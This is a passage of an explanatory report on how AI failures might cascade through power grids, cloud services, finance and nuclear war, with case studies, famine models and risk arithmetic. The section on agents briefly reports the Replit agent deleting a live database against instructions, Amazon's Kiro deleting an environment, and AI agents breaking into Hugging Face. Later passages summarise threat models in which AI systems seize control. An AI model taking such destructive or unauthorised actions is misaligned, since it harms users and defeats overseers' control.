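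Restarting a power grid requires constant communication between control rooms, power stations and substations, where lines meet and voltages change. Phones and data links need electricity too, so a restart depends on their batteries and backup generators. European rules require grid operators' voice links and essential substations to work for at least 24 hours without outside power. Public mobile networks usually fail sooner, and many masts in Spain and Portugal went down during the afternoon of the blackout.

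The trade site Power Peak Digest reported that the first attempts at a black start failed in some places and that certain lines tripped repeatedly. Still, Spain had eight electrical islands running by 3:30 p.m., and electricity from France and Morocco helped rebuild the grid. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, reported that all its substations had power by 4 a.m. and that it had restored 99.95 per cent of demand by 7 a.m.

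Spain's main grid came back in under 16 hours, within the 24 hours that essential equipment must be able to run without it. If a restart took several days, backup generators would need fuel deliveries while many filling stations could not pump fuel. A continent-wide blackout would also leave fewer working neighbouring grids to help with the restart.

Communications can fail this way without a blackout. In July 2022, a configuration error at the Canadian company Rogers cut off more than 12 million customers for about a day and stopped many card payments. Rogers engineers struggled to find the fault because the network they used to manage equipment depended on the one that had failed. Some could not phone colleagues because they were Rogers customers too.

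### One update, 8.5 million computers

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running Microsoft Windows. CrowdStrike's software was set to read 21 pieces of information but received only 20. The attempt to read the missing one crashed the computers, and many crashed again each time they restarted.

Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but many of these devices belonged to airlines, hospitals, banks, broadcasters and emergency call centres. Airlines cancelled more than 5,000 flights that day, and Delta Air Lines took about five days to recover. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, suffered $5.4 billion in direct losses, about 0.5 per cent of $1 trillion.

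The CrowdStrike outage was a common-cause failure and did not spread from one computer to another. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which spared computers that had been switched off or offline until then. Apple and Linux machines did not crash. Repairs were slow because staff often had to visit each computer, but the computers were undamaged, and about 99 per cent were working again after ten days.

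### An outage at Amazon Web Services

The October 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider, spread through dependencies between services. At AWS data centres in northern Virginia, two copies of an automatic program were updating the internet address of a widely used database service. The slower copy overwrote a new set of addresses with an old one, and a clean-up process then deleted the old set. The database was still running, but other systems could no longer find it.

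The outage disrupted banks, messaging services, games, airline systems and the British tax authority's website. Engineers repaired the address in less than three hours, but the outage lasted about 15 hours. The system that starts new virtual servers had fallen too far behind to catch up, so AWS had to limit new requests while engineers cleared the backlog. Restarting a cloud service, like restarting a power grid, can overload the parts that have just recovered.

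The damage was limited because AWS's other regions kept working, apart from some functions that relied on Virginia. Customers with copies of their systems elsewhere could switch to them. Engineers also turned off the faulty automation worldwide so it could not cause the same failure again.

### Data centres that disconnect together

AI is changing the grid most clearly through its heavy electricity use. Data centres protect their computers from voltage dips with batteries that take over within milliseconds, and from longer outages with generators. This works well for each data centre, but if many disconnect from the grid at once, supply suddenly exceeds demand and the grid's voltage and frequency rise.

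On 10 July 2024, a part failed on a high-voltage line in Virginia. The line's equipment repeatedly tried to reconnect it, causing six voltage dips in 82 seconds. No dip lasted longer than 66 milliseconds, and the grid's protection worked as intended. But NERC's *Incident Review* found that data centres had cut their demand by about 1,500 megawatts. Many had systems that typically switch to backup power after three dips in one minute. About 1,260 megawatts of demand dropped off the grid at the third dip and stayed off for hours because staff had to reconnect the data centres by hand.

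A similar loss followed in February 2025. NERC's chief engineer put it at 1,800 megawatts, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*. The grid operator PJM put it at about 1,500 megawatts.

A much larger one came on 22 July 2026, after a conductor on another Virginia line pulled loose. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presented the first findings for PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States. Data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power. The voltage rose, and about a minute later another 1,099 megawatts of load left the grid in response. PJM's net loss of load was about 3,800 megawatts, or nearly 4 per cent of its demand.

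The second wave made this a cascade, though a weak one. Each megawatt disconnected in the first wave led to about 0.37 megawatts disconnecting in the second, and there was no third wave. Equipment and operators brought the voltage down, and PJM rebalanced supply and demand within nine minutes. The data centres reconnected within half an hour. PJM found no significant effect on reliability, but one of its managers said that the data centres "should not disconnect from the grid" after such a routine fault.

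These figures cover all data centres, and no AI system made an error in any of the three events. But the growth of AI is making the groups of data centres larger. A campus approved in Utah would need 9 gigawatts, more than twice the 2026 loss, according to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand*. The risk also depends on the size of the grid. The operator of Texas's separate grid estimated in 2025 that a sudden loss of more than about 2,600 megawatts could push the frequency too high. PJM absorbed a bigger loss because it belongs to a far larger network.

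A local AI failure could directly cause such a loss of demand. In training, thousands of chips often start and stop work together, so a software fault that halted jobs at several data center campuses could remove a large load from the grid within seconds. In a paper cited in E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid*, scientists from Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI warned that swings in AI's power use can "cause physical damage" to the grid. No known blackout has started this way.

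Grid companies know little about how data centres would behave. SAN reports that NERC examined about 33,000 megawatts of data-centre demand and found that models could not predict how 77 per cent of it would respond. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (May 2026) asked grid companies to take seven actions, including collecting better data and installing fault recorders. Companies had to report their progress on these actions but did not have to carry them out.

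Binding rules are coming. POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (2026) reports that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates power transmission between US states, ordered NERC to propose mandatory standards by the end of the year. Patel (2026) reports in *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot* that the first standards passed their final ballot in October. Patel (2026) also reports, in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, that NERC and PJM sent the commission separate proposals in November. But Wharton said in his August presentation that NERC's first phase would not set a minimum voltage dip that data centres must withstand without disconnecting, and that he expected that requirement in 2027.

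The problem looks solvable. Wind and solar plants used to disconnect too readily in the same way, and PJM and the industry agreed on voluntary guidelines for them in 2019. But the Iberian blackout showed that unsuitable settings can remain in use for years.

### AI in control rooms

There is much less evidence of AI controlling the grid itself. In 2025 California's grid operator announced a trial of AI software that reads and summarises reports about equipment outages, but people still decide what to do with the information. Researchers have given AI more control in simulations. For example, the French grid operator RTE has run competitions in which AI agents reroute power around overloaded lines.

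AI controls some equipment that other services depend on. Google has used it to run data-centre cooling since 2018, with limits on what it can do and staff who can take over. Mobile phone companies use machine learning to adjust their networks and save power at quiet times. A bad decision by one of these systems might overheat a data centre or weaken phone coverage, but the damage would probably stay local unless many sites used the same software.

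Security agencies from the United States, Australia and other countries published guidance on AI in industrial control in December 2025. They advised operators to keep people responsible for safety decisions and warned against relying on language models for those decisions. NERC's 2026 alert and standards deal with AI as a user of electricity, so they would do little to prevent an AI mistake in a control room.

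For now, the main danger is probably that AI will give operators bad advice. An operator who relied on AI summaries could miss a failing line, much as FirstEnergy's operators did, especially if a summary based on old data showed no problems.

### Agents with permission to change live systems

AI agents already change computer systems that customers are using. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database despite instructions not to change anything. The customer eventually recovered the data.

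In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes at AWS the previous December, and that it caused a 13-hour interruption by deleting and recreating the environment it was working on. Amazon disputed this account, blaming an employee's overly broad permissions rather than the AI, and said the incident affected only a cost-tracking tool in one region.

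Both explanations can be true. The agent made a poor decision, which caused an outage only because the agent had broad permissions. A person could have made the same mistake, but an agent can make many changes before anyone reviews the first. The interruption stayed small because the service was minor and other regions did not depend on it. A similar mistake by an agent with the same permissions over an address system or a security update could have had effects closer to those of the AWS and CrowdStrike failures.

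AI agents have gone beyond their permissions, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face. No agent is publicly known to have disrupted a power grid or a national phone network.

### Shared suppliers and software flaws

*The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), a report mainly about environmental harm, says that a few advanced models dominate the AI industry and that this concentration amplifies risk. If a popular model became unavailable, many organisations would lose the same tool at once. Most could go back to working without it today, but this will become harder as they build more of their work around it. A model that kept running while giving bad answers could do more damage, because nobody would know to stop using it.

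The closest example so far is the Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025. Cloudflare carries traffic for about a fifth of the world's websites and uses a machine-learning model to tell people from automated programs. A database change doubled the size of a file that supplied data to this model. The file was then too large for the software that read it, which crashed across Cloudflare's network. The outage disrupted ChatGPT, the social network X and other services. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours, and everything worked normally within six.

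A file that existed only for the model caused ordinary software to fail, though the model itself made no errors. Cloudflare sent the file to its whole network within minutes. Its engineers at first suspected a cyberattack.

AI is also making it faster to find flaws in software. In a US government competition that ended in August 2025, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave selected organisations early access so they could begin repairs.

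Defenders benefit if they can repair flaws before anyone exploits them. This is harder for power stations and phone networks than for web browsers, because some infrastructure equipment runs for decades and operators may have to wait months for a planned shutdown to install an update. Finding flaws faster could therefore leave infrastructure exposed for longer than other systems, even if it makes most software safer over time.

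### Why most outages stay short

The systems that control power stations and substations are often separate from the public internet, so an AI agent or a faulty update may have no direct way in. But the separation is rarely complete, because companies need data from their equipment and suppliers often maintain it remotely. In December 2015, hackers moved from the office networks of Ukrainian electricity companies into their control systems and cut off power to about 225,000 customers.

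After the same attack, staff drove to substations, switched the equipment by hand and restored power within about six hours. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls, the attackers had left it largely undamaged, and the staff knew how to use it. A grid with hundreds of disabled substations would need far more crews.

Separate grids and differences in equipment also limit how far one fault can spread. North America has several large grids with limited links between them, and no electrical disturbance can pass from there to Europe. A power failure on several continents would therefore need a shared digital cause or several separate causes. CrowdStrike's faulty update reached computers worldwide within minutes, but it crashed only Windows machines running the company's software. A shared flaw in industrial equipment would probably affect different models and versions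 in different ways, though nobody has a full list of the equipment the world's utilities use.

Spare capacity matters less once a cascade is moving quickly. In February 2021, cold weather shut down many power stations in Texas, and the grid's frequency fell far enough that more stations would have disconnected automatically after nine minutes. Operators cut power to millions of customers and stopped the fall with 4 minutes and 37 seconds left. The grid operator said a total blackout could have lasted weeks or months. Many of the stations it would have needed to restart the grid after a blackout also had problems in the cold.

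These barriers make a long outage from a single AI fault unlikely. They are weakest when the fault occurs during a storm, a war or a cyberattack that has already used up spare equipment and staff.

### What could turn days into months?

Damaged equipment is the most likely reason for a blackout to last for months. In the 2003 and 2025 blackouts, relays and other protective devices disconnected lines and power stations before most of them were damaged. The disconnections spread the blackouts but left equipment that operators could restart. An AI fault that disabled these devices could therefore do more lasting damage than one that triggered them needlessly.

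Large transformers, which raise the voltage for long-distance lines and lower it again for cities, are especially hard to replace. They can weigh hundreds of tonnes, and many are custom-built for their site. A new one can take two to four years to arrive. Utilities keep spares and share some of them, but they don't have enough to replace the transformers across a large part of a grid.

A grid can lose transformers without a blackout. In April 2013, gunmen damaged 17 transformers at a substation near San Jose, California, but the utility avoided a blackout by rerouting power and completed repairs in 27 days. Other failures have caused long outages. In 1998, the four main cables supplying the business district of Auckland, New Zealand, failed one after another. The district had little or no reliable power for about five weeks, until engineers built a temporary line.

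Software can damage heavy equipment. In a 2007 test, researchers at a US government laboratory wrecked a diesel generator by sending harmful commands to its controls. *Business Blackout* (2015), a scenario by the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, describes malicious software damaging 50 generators and leaving 93 million Americans without power. It estimates a loss of $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version, which would approach the financial threshold for a global catastrophe. But the scenario assumes a skilled and deliberate attack. An AI accident would have to cause similar damage at many sites without anyone planning it.

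Lost expertise could also prolong an outage. Manual operation works only if enough people remember how to do it, and companies may employ fewer of them as they automate. A 2025 study of Polish doctors found that after their clinics introduced an AI tool that highlights growths during bowel examinations, the share of unaided examinations in which they found growths fell from 28 to 22 per cent. The study did not assign doctors at random, so other changes may explain part of the fall. Grid operators have even fewer chances to practise, since total blackouts are rare.

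### The human cost of long outages

Even short blackouts kill people. They stop lifts, air conditioning and home medical equipment, and people die in fires or from the fumes of badly placed generators. Researchers estimated that the 2003 blackout caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City, and longer outages have been much deadlier.

| Outage | Duration | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, 2003 | Up to 29 hours | About 90 |
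| Texas, 2021 | Up to several days | 246 in the state's count; about 700 in an independent estimate |
| Puerto Rico, 2017 | Up to 11 months | 2,975 in the government's accepted estimate |

The figures for Texas and Puerto Rico include deaths from extreme weather. Cold killed most of the people in the Texas count, although many would have survived with heating. In Puerto Rico, Hurricane Maria destroyed homes and roads as well as the grid. A household survey there gave a higher estimate of about 4,600 deaths, with a very wide margin of error, and attributed about a third of deaths to delayed or interrupted medical care.

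Puerto Rico had about 3.3 million people, so the accepted estimate means roughly 0.09 per cent of them died over almost six months. At that rate, an outage would have to affect about 1.1 billion people to kill one million. The rate could be much higher elsewhere, because Puerto Rico received fuel, generators and medical help from outside, and many residents left. A continent without power might get little help, and its water and sewage systems could fail for longer.

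Nobody knows how much higher the rate would be. The record supports the conclusion that an outage lasting months could kill thousands of people in a small territory that still receives help, and many more in a large region that does not. The widely repeated claim that 90 per cent of Americans would die within a year of a nationwide loss of power goes much further. It owes much to very weak evidence: at a congressional hearing in 2008, a congressman cited a novel, and the head of an official commission agreed that the figure was in the right range.

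## How much harm could these chains cause, and would the world recover?

A nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people directly and perhaps billions through famine. Financial and infrastructure failures would probably kill far fewer, unless they led to hunger, the collapse of a state or a war. Even in the worst famine estimate, about a billion people survive, so none of the three chains clearly leads to extinction. How well the survivors would recover is much less certain.

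| Chain | Upper range of harm | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 360 million deaths from the explosions and over 5 billion from famine | Climate and crop models of a war with 4,400 weapons |
| Financial crisis | $60 trillion to $200 trillion in lost output | An estimate of the long-term cost of the 2008 crisis |
| Infrastructure failure | Over a million deaths if more than a billion people lost power for months | Extrapolation from Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria |

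These figures measure different things, and none is a forecast. A war that began with an AI error could do as much damage as any other, although leaders who discovered the error might stop it sooner.

### How soot could cause a famine

A nuclear explosion over a city starts many fires at once. If there is enough to burn, they can merge into a firestorm, one huge fire whose heat draws in air from all sides and carries smoke upwards. The smoke contains soot, dark particles that absorb sunlight. In the lowest layer of the atmosphere, rain removes soot within days or weeks. The stratosphere, the layer above, has almost no rain, so soot there can last for years. Sunlight warms the soot, so it rises further and spreads around the world. Crops then get less light, warmth and rain.

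Forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 showed that sunlight can lift smoke this way. The smoke circled the world and lasted for months. But those fires produced at most 20,000 tonnes of soot, while the smallest war modelled in the best-known famine study would produce 5 million tonnes.

Lili Xia of Rutgers University and colleagues published that study in *Nature Food* in 2022. They put six amounts of soot into a climate model, used the results in crop and fishery models, and estimated how much food each country would have in the second year after a war. The table shows four of their scenarios. The smallest involves 15-kiloton weapons, each about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and the others involve 100-kiloton weapons.

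| War | Weapons | Soot (million tonnes) | Killed by explosions | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | 100 | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India–Pakistan | 250 | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| India–Pakistan | 500 | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and allies–Russia | 4,400 | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The often-quoted figure of 2 billion deaths after a war between India and Pakistan comes from the most severe scenarios. The largest war also includes attacks on China, Japan and several European countries. It cools farming regions by up to 14.8°C, and crops produce about 90 per cent fewer calories three to four years later. In the smallest war, crops produce 7 per cent fewer calories, which would still be the largest fall since United Nations records began in 1961.

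The number of deaths depends heavily on what people do with the remaining food. Xia and colleagues assumed that countries would stop trading food, use up their stores in the first year, and give people half of the grain that normally feeds animals. They also assumed that each country would feed as many people as it could keep alive and give the rest nothing.

They also tried much more hopeful assumptions, in which the world shared its food equally, wasted none at home and gave people all the crops now fed to animals. Under those assumptions, there would be enough food for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. The number of people who starve at that level of soot could therefore range from zero to 2.5 billion, depending on how food is used and shared. Equal sharing is very unlikely, because more than 700 million people were undernourished in 2020 even though the world had plenty of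 food. In the largest war, sharing could not make up for the lost harvests.

The study leaves out some adaptations, such as hardier crops, greenhouses and foods that need little sunlight. It also leaves out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would make the famine worse. In 2025 Yuning Shi and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University tested one adaptation, switching to maize varieties that mature quickly in cool weather. In their simulations, the largest war cut maize production by 80 per cent. Switching raised production by about 10 per cent compared with not switching, which made up only a small part of the loss.

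### The dispute over soot

Scientists generally agree that a large amount of soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet, but they disagree about how much soot a nuclear war would put there. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) finds that researchers at universities and civilian agencies mostly predict severe cooling, while scientists at Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, tend to be more sceptical.

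In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated a war with 100 nuclear weapons and found that too little soot would reach the stratosphere to cool the climate much. University scientists replied that the simulated city contained too little to burn. In 2020 Benjamin Wagman and colleagues at Livermore found that the cooling depended on how much fuel the fires had. Soot from fires with little fuel stayed low and soon disappeared, but fires with plenty of fuel sent up enough soot to cool the climate for several years.

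Even a large amount of smoke may not cool the climate if it stays low. In 1991 Iraqi forces set fire to more than 600 Kuwaiti oil wells. The astronomer Carl Sagan and others warned that the smoke could disrupt farming across Asia, but it stayed too low to do so. But hundreds of separate wells burn very differently from a city in a firestorm, so this case is weak evidence of how high soot would rise in a nuclear war.

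The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent review ordered by Congress, found large uncertainties at every step, particularly in how cities burn. Modern buildings contain different materials from those that burned in the Second World War, and a blast can put out flames as well as start them. The amount of soot that rain would remove is also largely unknown. The review did no modeling of its own and gave no new estimate of deaths.

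The committee also questioned the assumption in some earlier studies that countries would use all their weapons, and thought about half was more likely. Its own largest scenario has 2,000 warheads. It wanted future studies to include a realistic mix of targets inside and outside cities. Attacks on missile silos in farmland would produce less soot than attacks on cities but could produce more radioactive fallout, which the review did not cover.

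Using fewer weapons would not reduce famine proportionally. In Xia's study, the largest war between India and Pakistan uses 89 per cent fewer weapons than the war between the United States and Russia, but the number of people left without food is only 53 per cent lower. This comparison is rough because the targets also differ. Still, a smaller war could cause a very large famine if the weapons hit densely built cities.

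The National Academies review has not shown that the famine estimates are too high. At its launch, panel members asked researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the "realm of possible outcomes", according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects of nuclear war*. This request for better research did not include a lower estimate.

Ross, a critic of the weapons laboratories, doubts that they want a consensus, because they do not work with the university scientists who have studied the question for decades. But he also writes that neither side has been politically neutral. Closer cooperation would matter because the National Academies want the agency that oversees the laboratories to organise much of the new work on targets and urban fires. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own assessment in 2027.

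The largest war would be a global catastrophe even if no soot reached the stratosphere, because the explosions alone would kill hundreds of millions of people on several continents. The dispute over soot matters more for a war between India and Pakistan. Without global cooling, most of the deaths would be in South Asia, and other continents would suffer mainly from lost trade.

### Why crashes and outages usually kill fewer people

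Financial crises and most outages leave farms, factories and hospitals standing. Deep recessions in rich countries do not necessarily raise death rates. American life expectancy rose by about six years between 1929 and 1932, as the Great Depression deepened, although a bad influenza season had lowered the 1929 figure.

People in poorer countries have less protection from economic crises. The World Bank economists Jed Friedman and Norbert Schady estimated that the 2008 crisis caused 28,000 to 50,000 additional infant deaths in sub-Saharan Africa in 2009. In the mostly wealthy countries of the OECD, Mahiben Maruthappu and colleagues (2016) linked unemployment after 2008 to about 260,000 additional cancer deaths. They found that universal health coverage protected patients. Their evidence is correlational, so part of the increase may have had other causes.

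Hunger could raise the toll much further, especially if governments react badly. The price of rice roughly tripled in early 2008, although the world had no serious shortage. India, Vietnam and other exporters had restricted sales to protect their own people, and importers hurried to buy what was left. In Haiti, riots over food prices led the senate to dismiss the prime minister. An AI-driven financial crisis or a long communications failure could start similar hoarding by making it hard to pay for food or find out how much is available.

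Outages can also cause medical shortages far away. When Hurricane Maria cut Puerto Rico's power in 2017, it interrupted production at factories that made small bags of saline, the salt solution hospitals use to give drugs. Hospitals across the United States ran short. They found other suppliers and other ways to give the drugs, but this would be harder if factories in several countries stopped at once.

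The collapse of a state can be deadlier than a crash or an outage. After the Soviet Union broke up, Russia went through years of economic and political upheaval, and male life expectancy fell by about six years between 1990 and 1994. Estimates of the extra deaths over the decade run into the millions. Heavy drinking contributed to many of them, and the collapse had causes that no software fault could reproduce. But the case shows that a failing economy and government can cause deaths on the scale of a global catastrophe without a major war or famine.

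### How the chains could combine

Some links between the three chains have already occurred, while others exist only in models or as conjecture.

| Link | Status |
|---|---|
| A communications fault cuts off missile warning | Observed |
| A blackout produces a false sign of a nuclear explosion | Observed |
| Either event leads to a nuclear launch | Conjectured |
| Financial pressure changes the course of a war | Observed |
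| War interrupts supplies of energy or chip materials | Observed |
| War over Taiwan causes a global economic crisis | Modelled |
| One AI fault sets off all three chains | Conjectured |

On 24 November 1961, Strategic Air Command lost contact with both NORAD and the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. An attack could have had the same effect, so officers ordered bomber crews to prepare for take-off. A bomber already flying near Thule then reported that the base was intact. The supposedly separate communication lines all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated.

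In November 1965, a power failure across much of the north-eastern United States caused another false alarm. The government had installed sensors near cities to detect nuclear explosions. Two of them had faulty circuits and reported explosions instead of a loss of power. The civilian emergency command centre went on full alert, but the military did not.

Neither outage led to a launch, and modern warning systems have more backups. A similar fault would still be more dangerous during a crisis.

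An AI-driven financial crash could discourage governments from war or make it more tempting. In 1956 Britain joined an invasion of Egypt to regain control of the Suez Canal, but it soon accepted a ceasefire after the United States refused to help support the pound. In 1982 Argentina's military government invaded the Falkland Islands during a severe recession. Many historians think it hoped to regain public support, though Argentina had long claimed the islands.

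War can also damage finance and infrastructure. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 stopped production at two Ukrainian companies that supplied about half of the world's neon for chipmaking. Russia also cut most of its gas supplies to Europe, which raised energy prices sharply. A war over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, could do much more damage. Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that it would cost about $10 trillion, or a tenth of annual world output. Power grids and phone networks need chips, so a long war could also make their equipment harder to repair.

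These links could form a loop in which an outage worsens a military crisis and the resulting war causes more outages. The National Academies warn that supply chains, finance and communications could spread the effects of a local nuclear shock worldwide. But nobody has observed a full loop, and the separate examples do not show how likely one is.

### Harm that builds up before the final shock

A weak trigger can do more damage if earlier problems have used up a society's capacity to cope. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) builds a theory of existential risk from AI on this idea.

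In the familiar scenario, which she calls the "decisive" hypothesis, one system far more capable than people causes a sudden catastrophe. Her alternative, the "accumulative" hypothesis, is that many smaller disruptions gradually weaken economies, governments and public trust until a triggering event, possibly a modest one, causes a collapse from which society cannot recover.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040. AI has filled public debate with false information, eliminated many jobs, expanded surveillance and made cyberattacks easier. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Blackouts bring down weakened financial markets, distrust prevents governments from cooperating, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The final trigger in this scenario is a deliberate attack, but an accidental failure of the same size would hit the same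 weakened institutions.

Bales (2025) makes a related argument in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*. A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse. In his model, AI causes several kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, accidents, disinformation and unemployment. Together these do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone, and the combined harm causes or amounts to an existential catastrophe.

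His case for INTERACTION is that AI could weaken a society's response to later problems in four ways. Inequality could cause unrest and leave governments less able to act. Constant emergencies could exhaust money and staff, as COVID-19 did in British hospitals. Wealthy people might escape the worst effects and see little reason to help. Disinformation could stop people from agreeing on what had gone wrong.

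Bales sees three possible routes from there to existential catastrophe: a small group could gain extreme and lasting power, people could gradually hand control to competing AI systems, or AI systems could seize it. None requires a sudden accident. He mentions only in a footnote that a weakened society might be more vulnerable to nuclear war. He claims his model is plausible enough to investigate, not that its outcome is likely.

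In both accounts, damage has to build up faster than people repair it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each disruption destroys 10 per cent of a society's remaining capacity to cope. If the society regains half of all the capacity it has lost before the next disruption, its capacity before each disruption settles at 91 per cent of the original level. If it regains only 5 per cent of the loss, its capacity settles at 34 per cent. If each disruption destroys a fraction *d* and the society regains a fraction *r* of its total loss, capacity settles at *r*/(*r* + *d* − *rd*). A shock that takes half of the original capacity to manage would overwhelm only the society that recovers more slowly.

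Neither paper measures how quickly real societies recover, and the record is mixed. COVID-19 overwhelmed hospitals and divided the public, but scientists developed vaccines within a year and world output passed its 2019 level in 2021. Bales acknowledges that a dramatic AI accident could encourage regulation that prevents other harms, but he focuses on cases where the damage outweighs such benefits. Stauffer and colleagues, however, list the erosion of trust and cooperation among the features shared by hazards that could become global.

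Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 showed. This connectedness is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread further than in the past, but it does not show that the collapse would be permanent. During the pandemic, the same connections also carried vaccines and loans to countries that needed them.

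### What could help the world recover?

In Xia's simulations of the largest war, most countries cannot feed even a quarter of their people, but Australia's wheat harvest changes little or even grows. New Zealand also does better than most countries. Both would probably receive many refugees. Even a region with plenty of food could struggle to harvest and deliver it after world trade stopped. New Zealand's farms, for example, depend on imported fuel, and the country closed its only oil refinery in 2022.

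Substitution also limits damage. After Ukraine's neon producers closed, chipmakers used their reserves and bought from other suppliers. European countries cut their gas use by about 18 per cent between August 2022 and March 2023 and imported more gas from elsewhere. These adjustments were possible because most of the world economy was still working, and they would be much harder if a war had disabled the alternative suppliers too.

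Bombed cities have recovered with outside help, but the survivors of a global nuclear war might have nobody to help them. Hiroshima restarted part of its tram service three days after the atomic bomb and regained its wartime population in little more than a decade. Donald Davis and David Weinstein (2002) found that most bombed Japanese cities regained their earlier size relative to other Japanese cities within about 15 years. During the recovery, undamaged regions supplied food and materials, and Japan received American aid.

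The Black Death is a better guide to losses across a whole continent. It killed at least a third of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, and the population took more than 150 years to recover. Farming, towns and governments survived. However, most people then grew food locally and did not depend on electricity, so modern cities may be less resilient.

### Why a catastrophe may not mean extinction

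Sienicki and Sienicki point out that anyone arguing that humanity would go extinct must explain why people in different places, with different resources, would all fail to survive and adapt. In Xia's worst scenario, about 1.4 billion of 6.7 billion people would still have food. Even if all the direct deaths came from that group, about a billion people would remain, roughly the world's population in 1800.

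Extinction would require something more, such as a much longer loss of food production or a second catastrophe that reached survivors everywhere. If 99.9 per cent of today's population died, about 8 million people would still be alive. They might be too scattered to help one another, and later disasters could kill many of them, but financial crashes and blackouts provide no evidence that this would happen.

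Humanity could survive a catastrophe and never recover. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish extinction from two other permanent outcomes. Civilisation could collapse, or people could lose any real influence over their future, even if they remained healthy and wealthy. Kasirzadeh and Bales also count some outcomes with many survivors as existential catastrophes, so evidence against extinction alone does not refute their arguments.

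Anyone who claims that a collapse would be permanent has to explain why many generations of survivors could never rebuild. One possible reason is that people have already used much of the coal and oil that was easiest to reach. The scientist Lewis Dartnell argued in 2015 that a second industrial revolution without fossil fuels might be possible but would be much harder. Survivors would have some advantages over the first industrial societies, including books and refined metals left from before the collapse and the knowledge that electricity and vaccines work.

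## How likely are these chains, and how could anyone tell?

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely an AI failure is to cause a global catastrophe through any of the three chains. Analysts can measure some of the early steps, such as how often false alarms occur, but the last steps have never happened. Even for the best-studied case, a nuclear war that starts with a false alarm, one model's estimates range from about 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 14 per year.

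### Multiplying along a chain

The usual method takes the number of triggers per year and multiplies it by the chance that each barrier fails, given that the earlier ones have already failed. For three barriers A, B and C, the expected number of catastrophes per year is:

triggers per year × P(A fails) × P(B fails, given A has) × P(C fails, given A and B have)

Suppose each of the three barriers fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in 1,000 triggers. Now suppose a shared cause, such as a flaw in an AI model that all three use, disables them all in 5 per cent of triggers, while each barrier still fails one time in ten overall. All three would then fail together about 50 times in 1,000.

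| | Independent barriers | Barriers with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| A fails | 10% | 10% |
| B fails, given A has | 10% | 53% |
| C fails, given A and B have | 10% | 95% |
| All three fail | 0.1% | 5% |
| Average gap between catastrophes, with two triggers a year | 500 years | 10 years |

An engineer who tested each barrier separately would measure a failure rate of 10 per cent in both cases and miss the fifty-fold difference. To find it, the engineer would have to test the barriers together or trace which components they share.

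### Long stories and many routes

If a story has five steps and each has an 80 per cent chance given the ones before, the whole story has a 33 per cent chance. But adding detail often makes a story feel more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off all diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off all relations. The second group's average estimate was more than three times as high, even though every case that fits the longer story also fits the shorter one.

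The opposite mistake is to reject one route to catastrophe and conclude that catastrophe is unlikely. If twenty independent routes each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one will is about 2 per cent. Disproving one barely changes that total. Routes that depend on the same step, such as a president believing a false warning, overlap and so add less to the total.

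### What near misses can prove

A near miss shows that the early steps of a chain can happen and which barrier stopped them, but it is much weaker evidence of how often that barrier would fail. If each serious false alarm has a chance p of leading to war, the chance that four pass peacefully is (1 − p)⁴, which falls below 5 per cent only when p is above about 53 per cent. Four alarms without war are therefore compatible, at the 95 per cent level, with any chance of war per alarm from almost zero to about 53 per cent.

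This calculation treats the alarms as independent and alike, although officers could check some of them much faster than others.

Counting smaller events does not solve the problem. None of the 3,703 routine calls that American command posts held in 18 months led to war, which puts an upper limit of about 0.08 per cent on the chance that any one call will. At almost 2,500 calls a year, that limit would still allow two wars a year. Only more years without war can lower the annual limit. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) calculates that 37 years without such a war between the United States and Russia are compatible with an annual chance of up to 8 per cent.

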